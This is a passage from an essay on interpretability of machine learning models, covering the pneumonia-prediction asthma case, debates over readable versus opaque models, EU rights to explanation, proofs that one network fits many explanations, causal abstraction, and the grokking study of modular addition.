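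This kind of pluralism still allows each question to have a single right answer. A harder question is whether researchers who all want to find the algorithm inside one network could divide the network into parts in different ways and all be right. Freeborn describes a case where this question arises. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could reconstruct the board from its activations. At first they described each square as black, white or empty, and they needed a second, nonlinear network to read the board out. Neel Nanda later described the squares as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, and a weighted sum of activations was then enough. Both descriptions give the same board. Nanda's is simpler to read out, which is some evidence that the network uses it, but only on the assumption that later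 layers also use weighted sums to read what earlier layers have stored.

Philosophers of science know from biology that a system can be divided into parts in more than one way. An anatomist separates the heart from the lungs, while a physiologist who studies oxygen supply may treat them as one system. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Iwan Williams and colleagues write that how to decompose a network is one of the questions philosophers could help with. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that explaining a system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, so they recommend that AI researchers use the coordinated strategies with which life scientists discover how a complex organism is organised.

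Interventions on a network can rule out many decompositions, as the activations 5 and 0 ruled out one account of the absolute-value network. If two decompositions predicted the result of every possible intervention equally well, no experiment on the network could decide between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would then need some other reason to call one of them the network's own explanation. A pluralist could keep both and use whichever made the network easier to predict or repair.

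## Arguments over whether interpretability is needed at all

Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, and a hospital could likewise use an accurate network without deciding what would count as an explanation of it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it should. The pneumonia case that Lipton retold is a good test of their positions because the developers' reasons for rejecting their most accurate model are on record.

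### What the pneumonia models learned

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

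The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one rule revealed the pattern Lipton described. Asthma seemed to lower the risk of death, but only because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Sending them home based on the model's predictions would have put them in danger.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but decided not to use the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

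Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the old datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. The model gives each fact its own score, does the same for ten pairs of facts, and adds everything up:

$\log\dfrac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$

Here $p$ is the patient's probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a starting score that is the same for everyone, and $f_j$ is the score for fact $j$. Each $f_j$ can be a curve of almost any shape, rather than the straight line that logistic regression requires, and a doctor can view it as a graph. A total of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, which is close to the average. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point would raise that 10% to about 23%.

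The asthma graph showed that the new model had learned the old pattern. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk summary published by the science association AAAS, the old networks had probably learned it, but the readable rules didn't include it. The heart rate graph exposed a flaw in the data, which had no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had recorded every normal rate as zero.

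The graphs could not explain any of these patterns. People worked out the reason for the asthma pattern from what they knew about hospitals. The model also could not supply the correct risk for asthma, because few asthmatic patients in the data had gone without intensive care. Deleting the asthma graph makes asthma neutral, although it is dangerous for patients who stay at home, so doctors would have to redraw the graph using their own judgement.

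### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Rudin mainly objects to explanations that come from a second model built to imitate the first. A perfect imitation could simply replace the original. Any other imitation is wrong about the original in some cases, such as one in ten if the two models agree 90% of the time, and users can't tell which cases those are.

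An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different information. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret commercial model that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so the imitation could not show what COMPAS used.

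The pneumonia researchers had a similar problem. They used the readable rules to guess what the networks had learned, and the rules included the asthma pattern but not the one for chest pain. They had trained the rules on patients' records rather than on the networks' outputs, so this was not quite the kind of imitation Rudin criticises. But it had the weakness Rudin describes, since the rules lacked a pattern that the networks had probably learned.

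Rudin's argument about perfect imitations does not apply to every explanation. "The network lowers the risk if the patient has asthma" could be true and useful even though it could not replace the network. A complete trace of a network's calculations matches the network perfectly, but replacing the network with the trace would make nothing easier to read. Rudin also objects that partial explanations can leave out too much. In one example, the saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of the same photograph.

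Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those facts, most people's records will contain at least one error. When Rudin worked with a team on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods they used differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and they gained more from readable results that helped them correct the data.

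The pneumonia case partly supports this claim. The newer readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. It also came close to the old networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same dataset. However, this model did not exist in the 1990s, so choosing logistic regression then meant accepting worse predictions. Whether there is a trade-off between readability and accuracy depends on which readable methods people have invented so far.

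The argument also depends on how large a model can get before people can no longer read it. Caruana and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each patient. The model had more than 4,000 graphs. For each of three patients, they showed only the six that added most to the predicted risk. Those graphs can explain a prediction, but a doctor looking for another pattern like the one for asthma might have to check thousands.

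### Trusting a model because it passes tests

Some philosophers think that a model's track record can justify relying on it even if nobody can explain how it works. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) discusses this view, known as reliabilism. Alex John London compares models to medical treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London would therefore judge models as doctors judge drugs, preferably with randomised trials that measure whether patients do better.

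Building on research on computer simulations, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a model if people have validated it, checked that it is robust, considered its past successes and failures, and drawn on expert knowledge. They think transparency could be an extra safeguard but may not be enough by itself.

A reliabilist can say that the pneumonia networks were accurate and that the mistake would have been to use them for the wrong purpose. They estimated

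$P(\text{death given the usual care}),$

but the hospital needed to know

$P(\text{death if the patient is sent home}).$

Testing a model on the records of past patients checks how well it predicts outcomes under the treatment they received, but not what would happen without that treatment. Caruana (2022), in the slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, similarly distinguishes between two uses of the readable model. It is correct without repair for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Nobody needs to look inside a model to see that records of treated patients are a poor guide to what happens without treatment.

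This explains why the networks were dangerous, but it doesn't identify the patients they put in danger. A randomised trial might have identified them, but only by sending some patients home on a network's advice, which was the risk researchers had shelved the networks to avoid. Patients in a trial could also do better on average while those with asthma did worse. Researchers would notice this only if they looked at asthmatic patients separately, which they would be more likely to do if they already suspected a problem.

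Grote objects that a network's trial results are less likely than a drug's to carry over to a new hospital. One network for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting. Researchers who examined networks for diagnosing Covid-19 from chest X-rays found that many relied on details such as text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote also thinks London's approach leaves doctors little to do except defer to the network. Grote finds Durán and Jongsma's conditions more promising but too vague. They define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a very poor model would qualify.

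Not all of these examples support the case for interpretability. The Covid-19 study supports Grote, because the researchers found out what the networks relied on. In the Thai case, using the network in a real clinic exposed the failure, and a reliabilist could take that as a reason for more such testing. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new conditions.

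### Replacing interpretability with its purposes

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that words such as "interpretable" and "opaque" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures what they mean. Krishnan adds that people tend to want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. They should state that aim directly and consider every way of achieving it, Krishnan argues, because describing the problem as a lack of interpretability already assumes one solution.

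Checking a model's outputs works well for detecting some kinds of discrimination. A bank can compare how often its network refuses applicants from different ethnic groups, and how often it is wrong about each group, without knowing how the network reaches its decisions.

In the pneumonia case, the aim was to avoid sending home patients who needed treatment. The researchers could have changed the entry for asthma in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and run the network again. If the predicted risk fell, they would have found the pattern without a readable model. They could have tested all 46 facts this way, so the case is weaker evidence for inherently interpretable models than it first appears. But the effect of one fact in a network may depend on others, and there are 1,035 possible pairs of facts, besides larger groups. The researchers would also probably have had no reason to test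 for the missing heart rates. The readable model had the advantage of revealing problems that people had not thought to look for.

Some researchers would call this experiment with the asthma entry a post hoc explanation, and others would call it an ordinary test. Krishnan could cite the disagreement as more evidence that the terms are unclear. A vague term can be useful, though. Rudin agrees that no definition of interpretability suits every field, but can still name properties that help in particular fields, such as using few inputs or never lowering the predicted risk when a certain input gets worse.

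Grote also begins with purposes, but concludes that interpretability matters for two of them. Developers need to check whether a model will work in other hospitals, and doctors need to know when to overrule it. Grote thinks post hoc methods can help but are too unreliable to use alone, and prefers models designed to be interpretable. Simple models such as decision trees are unlikely to match deep networks on medical images, so Grote favours deep networks with an interpretable component. One such network, from Barnett and colleagues, classifies a lump on a mammogram by comparing it with typical cases it learned, partly from images that radiologists had marked. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it remained unclear whether an unrestricted network would have done better, or whether the comparisons reduce doctors' errors.

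Grote sees the choice as partly a value judgement, and would rather have a stable model that people understand fairly well than one that performs brilliantly in some conditions and fails badly in others. But a readable model isn't necessarily more stable. The readable pneumonia model learned the same dangerous pattern as the older models, and its advantage was that doctors could find and correct it. They would still have to notice it, and Grote cites research suggesting that people struggle to spot errors even in quite simple readable models.

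### What companies owe the people they refuse

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had judged, using an automated assessment, that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

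EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, since a 2023 ruling, a credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A court in Vienna, hearing the case of a woman known as CK who had been given a credit score, asked the EU's highest court what the information must include. The Vienna court's appointed expert wanted CK to receive her data, the formula, the value the scoring company had given her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

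The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company cannot use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for not explaining them. The deduction from the weights that Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation would therefore not meet this standard.

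The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. But several such statements can be true at once. Under the bank's three-input rule, the refused applicant would have got the loan with one fewer late payment, or with a debt of 6 instead of 8. The ruling doesn't specify which statement to give, so a company could choose the least embarrassing one.

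The Viennese court had worried that companies could give false explanations if nobody could check them. The Court of Justice ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling did not give CK an automatic right to see other people's scores. It also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

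A good test record would not release a company from these duties. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, and even a very accurate scoring system may be wrong about a particular customer. Krishnan might ask whether something other than an explanation, such as a staff review, could protect that customer. EU law already gives people the right to human intervention, but the Court treated the explanation as necessary for using that right effectively.

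The ruling best fits the view that interpretability lies in a person's understanding, because a complete account of the model is not enough if the customer can't follow it. The explanation must also be faithful to the procedure the company actually applied. An inherently interpretable model would make both conditions easier to meet, although the company would still have to explain it. But the Court was deciding what companies owe their customers, and engineers looking for a hidden fault in the same model might need the formula that the Court considered useless to CK.

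The EU's AI Act contains another right to explanation. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right covers certain high-risk uses of AI, and only decisions that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the rule in CK's case, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could apply when a loan officer makes the final choice using a network's score.

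This right was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July. The amendment postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those uses include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to explanation is in a different chapter, and the law firm Steptoe writes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. It is therefore uncertain whether a refused borrower can rely on the right before December 2027, though the data protection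 right that CK used already applies.

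## Proofs that one network can fit many explanations

A company explaining a refusal can often choose among several true statements about what would have changed the result. Researchers have a similar choice even when they can see every weight in a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network are identifiable, or whether different explanations of the same behaviour would pass the same tests.

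### Two circuits with the same outputs

Suppose a device has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. An engineer could build it from logic gates in at least two ways. Circuit A checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one input is 0, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. Circuit B checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

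| a | b | A: at least one | A: not both | A: output | B: a without b | B: b without a | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns agree in every row, and the rows cover every possible input, so nobody could tell from the outputs which circuit is in the device. But the intermediate columns differ, so an engineer could find out by opening the device and measuring the wires. This is harder with a neural network, because its activations are numbers such as 0.3 or 1.7, and somebody has to decide which count as 0 and which as 1.

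### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute whether exactly one of a and b is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they tried both main strategies in mechanistic interpretability.

In one strategy, the researcher first looks for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that still gives every right answer on its own. The researcher then interprets each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. The interpretation has to be consistent, meaning that reading some neurons as 0s and 1s and applying the gate gives the same result as letting the network calculate the next neuron and then reading that. Méloux and colleagues found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

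The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. The test is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the network on one input, records the activations of some neurons, and pastes them into a run on another input. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and the two outputs should match. For example, when both inputs are 1, circuit A has a 0 for "not both" and outputs 0. Pasting in the 1 that this step has when only b is 1 changes the output to 1. If a neuron carries out the "not both" step, pasting in its activation from the run where only b is 1 should also change the network's output to 1. Méloux and colleagues required a match for every pair of inputs and every intermediate step. They tested only two algorithms on this network and found that 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to its neurons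 passed.

Some of these explanations conflict less than one would expect from the totals. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for another network with the same task, of which four passed the interchange test. All four are built from "at least one" and "both", or their opposites, and none is circuit B. Two of them, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which activations they label 1. The interventions therefore eliminated most of the candidate algorithms but did not determine where in the network the surviving ones are, since either of two neurons could hold the "at least one" step.

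The circuit search left deeper disagreements, such as the 24 interpretations of one circuit in this network. The circuit's boundary values imply that one neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. Half the interpretations have the cutoff between 0 and 1 below the middle values, so that the neuron means "not both", and the rest have it above them, so that the neuron means "neither". Allowing three values instead of two would remove this disagreement, because a researcher could then say that the neuron represents how many inputs are 1. The number of explanations therefore depends partly on the terms researchers permit.

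As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations also rose, from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one passing match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They acknowledge that large language models might differ, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

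Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues are open to the view that having several explanations doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could still be right that each network has a single internal explanation, because a stricter test might reject all but one. But a researcher whose explanation passes the current tests has little reason to think it is that one.

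### Algorithms as abstractions of networks

The interchange test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, a simpler algorithm explains a network if interventions on the two correspond. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),$

where $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The mapping $\tau$ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values. A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or make the matching intervention on the algorithm and run that. Both routes must lead to the same place.

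Their main example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that either both contain matching pictures or neither does. A natural algorithm compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the two answers. Geiger and colleagues describe a handmade network in which two neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ for the first pair. These activations are equal only when the pictures match, so $\tau$ can translate "equal activations" as "same".

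Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In one that had learned the task, Geiger and other collaborators could not find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons. They did find the comparisons after rotating the activations, which means replacing them with certain weighted sums of themselves. Mappings made of weighted sums are called linear, and most researchers in the field use only these, although the general definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear mappings.

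*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even a perfect match between interventions on an algorithm and on a network does not by itself determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Researchers need a further condition that assigns each variable its own part of the network.

### When the mapping can be anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible mapping of each layer's activations, they can match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof covers interventions that paste in values which real inputs can produce, and it makes five assumptions:

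- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right outputs for the task.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. The second is that every input leaves different activations, so a mapping can work out the input from them and then calculate any step of any algorithm. The third is that some activations lead to each output, so the mapping can also convert the result of an intervention into activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output. In effect, the mapping runs the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect information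 about the network.

They also trained such mappings. In one task, a language model has to finish a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one intermediate step records whether the giver was named first or second. When the mapping was a second neural network, even language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all, got a perfect score on the interchange test. A perfect score may therefore reflect what the mapping has learned rather than what the model does.

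Linear mappings gave more sensible results. Their scores roughly followed the model's own progress on the task during training, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. The dilemma in their title is that a linear mapping may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way, while an unrestricted one can find any algorithm. Researchers who choose linear mappings assume something about how networks store information, which is part of what they wanted to discover.

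The theorem shows that causal abstraction alone can't single out a network's true algorithm. It doesn't show that a network uses every algorithm for its task, or that restricted mappings would find more than one. It also proves only that a mapping exists. In the picture task, one algorithm scored about 50% with every mapping that Sutter and colleagues trained, probably because the mappings were too small.

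Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who used loose mappings between physical states and computations to argue that carrying out a computation is a trivial property. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the mapping would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well, because people usually want an explanation to predict what will happen with new inputs.

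If a child succeeds at the picture task with shapes and faces by comparing the pictures in each pair, she should also succeed with up and down arrows, provided she can tell them apart. A mapping fitted only to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. In the mango task, for example, Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted mapping worked on new sentences with names from its training data but scored poorly on sentences with new names. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and others, in which using only linear mappings to locate an algorithm's variables in a language model helped predict the model's answers to unusual versions of a question, such as one with a price in Turkish lira.

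Prediction on new inputs is a good reason to restrict the mapping, but it doesn't determine which restriction to use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps with a limit on how much they can magnify activations. Other researchers have trained small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, which a linear mapping would miss. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task. So if only one algorithm fits under a given restriction, the case for calling it the true one is no stronger than the case for that restriction.

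### Scores that fit many networks

Many post hoc explanations give each input a score for its contribution to the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, do this by comparing the case with a baseline, such as a set of typical applicants or an all-black image. Both methods are complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

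$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score for input $j$, $x$ is the case being explained, and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. Both methods are also linear in the sense that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

For the bank's three-input rule, such scores are informative. Suppose the baseline is one applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and one late payment. The rule gives this applicant a total of 60 and the refused applicant a total of 36. The difference of −24 consists of −20 for income, +6 for debt and −10 for late payments, and each figure correctly reflects that input's weight in the rule.

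In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this reliability disappears for models as flexible as neural networks. Suppose two networks use only income, and both give a total of 36 at the refused applicant's income of 40 and at the new baseline of 80. Since the totals are equal, completeness and linearity force both methods to give income a score of zero in both networks. But around an income of 40, one network adds 2 points for each extra thousand, while the other subtracts 2. A raise of two thousand would bring the total to 40 in the first network, enough to get the loan, and lower it to 32 in the second. From the score of zero, the applicant cannot tell which network the bank has, or even that income matters.

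The general proof does the same for any behaviour near the applicant and any score. It assumes that the input can vary around its actual value, that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, and that the models could include functions made of straight pieces. Networks whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero satisfy the last condition. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a network has a certain behaviour. Then

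$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$

where sensitivity is the worst rate of correct "yes" answers across networks that have the behaviour, and specificity is the worst rate of correct "no" answers across networks with the contrasting behaviour. Tossing a coin does just as well, with 0.5 for each.

Without further assumptions, people cannot reliably use the scores to tell whether raising or lowering an input would help someone, or whether a model reacts to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. People still use them this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero SHAP scores to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's survival results.

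Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the scores work better on networks that people train in practice, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as measuring how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

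They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. About 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful reaction to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Krishnan similarly advises stating the purpose and looking for the most direct way to achieve it.

The theorem shows that one set of scores fits many networks, which differs from Méloux and colleagues' finding of many explanations for a single network. It does not directly settle whether a network has one true explanation, because the scores could fail to reveal one that exists.

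### Definitions based on causes and symmetries

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state what quantity they are measuring, which interventions they allow, and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. They don't require a single explanation. They call a group of indistinguishable explanations an equivalence class. Two explanations that differ only in whether they label a neuron "both" or "not both" could belong to one class, and for most purposes researchers wouldn't need to choose between them. How small the class has to be depends on the task. Someone who wants to edit a single fact in the model needs to separate variables that could stay mixed if the goal were only to sort the model's activations into two groups.

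Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of causal question, using the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If some activations predict refusals, they are associated with refusing. If changing them makes refusals more common, they affect refusing, at least under the conditions tested. The third question is whether the chatbot would have refused a particular request that it answered if those activations had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, for instance when a paper announced "the circuit" for a behaviour after finding a circuit that worked. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

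Some researchers think success on practical tests is enough, whatever is inside the network. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the same tests but fail elsewhere.

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) start from the user instead. A symmetry is a change that leaves something important the same, as turning a ball preserves its shape. They now hold that interpretability requires being able to predict a model's outputs, but that this is not enough, so the loan officer who predicts refusals without knowing about postcodes would no longer qualify on predictions alone. They add three requirements. The model should keep only the information it needs for the task, its concepts should mean what the user means by them, and it should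 have a form that the user can reason about. They hypothesise that these four conditions are sufficient, but have not proved it.

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, turns similar ideas into tests. If enlarging an apple raises the user's rating of its size, it should raise the model's rating too. And if all the concepts the user shares with the model stay fixed, the output should stay fixed. The bank's network fails this second test for an officer who thinks only in terms of income, debt and late payments, because changing only the postcode can change the score. An officer who also thinks about postcodes might reach a different verdict on the same network. The paper allows for this, and compares choosing different premises about the user to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry. On this approach, no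 single explanation has to be right for everybody.

Joshi and colleagues object that the symmetry proposal doesn't specify how breaking a symmetry leads to practical failures. They also worry that researchers who insist on human concepts will overlook parts of a network that matter but don't fit those concepts. The test with fixed concepts reduces this worry a little. It would show the officer that the score depends on something besides income, debt and late payments, but not that the missing concept was the postcode.

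## Small networks whose learned algorithm has been worked out

Researchers may be able to work out how a network operates if it is small and its task is simple, even though many explanations could fit it in principle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder. People use the same arithmetic, modulo 12, to read a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15, and 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112.

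### From memorising to generalising

Nanda and colleagues used a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It had a single attention layer, which calculated from the input how much each part of the input should contribute to the next step, followed by a layer of 512 neurons. The network took two numbers and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

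The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had apparently memorised the training pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until about 10,000 rounds of training, then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

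### Adding angles

The network represents each of the 113 numbers as a learned list of values. Nanda and colleagues noticed that these values rise and fall in regular waves as the number goes from 0 to 112. The cosine and sine of an angle are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so waves like these can place the numbers around a circle. They used this pattern and the weights of the later layers to work out the network's algorithm, which is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock.

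Each hour takes up 30°, so if 0 is at 0°, then 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The coordinates of 7 are (−0.87, −0.5) and those of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87). Two trigonometric identities turn these into the coordinates of the combined angle:

$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y = (-0.87)(-0.5) - (-0.5)(-0.87) = 0$

$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y = (-0.5)(-0.5) + (-0.87)(-0.87) \approx 1$

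The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the position of 3. The algorithm scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and this point. The right answer, 3, scores 1. Its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the numbers next to it, but the network has several circles with the numbers in different orders. Suppose a second circle moves on by 150° per hour instead of 30°. Then 7 is at 330° and 8 is at 120°. These add up to 450°, which is the same as 90°, and 3 is again at that angle. But 2 and 4 are now far from it and score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 3 a total of 2, and no other number gets more than 1.

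The network trained modulo 113 used five circles. Its score for a possible answer $c$ was approximately

$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52,$

where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $k$ sets how far each circle moves per step, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight the circle gets.

### Testing the account

The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, but the waves could still have been a by-product that the network did not use. To test this, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

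| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with wave formulas | 3% higher |
| Keep only the ten sums of neuron activations that the account predicts (a cosine and a sine for each circle) | 50% lower |
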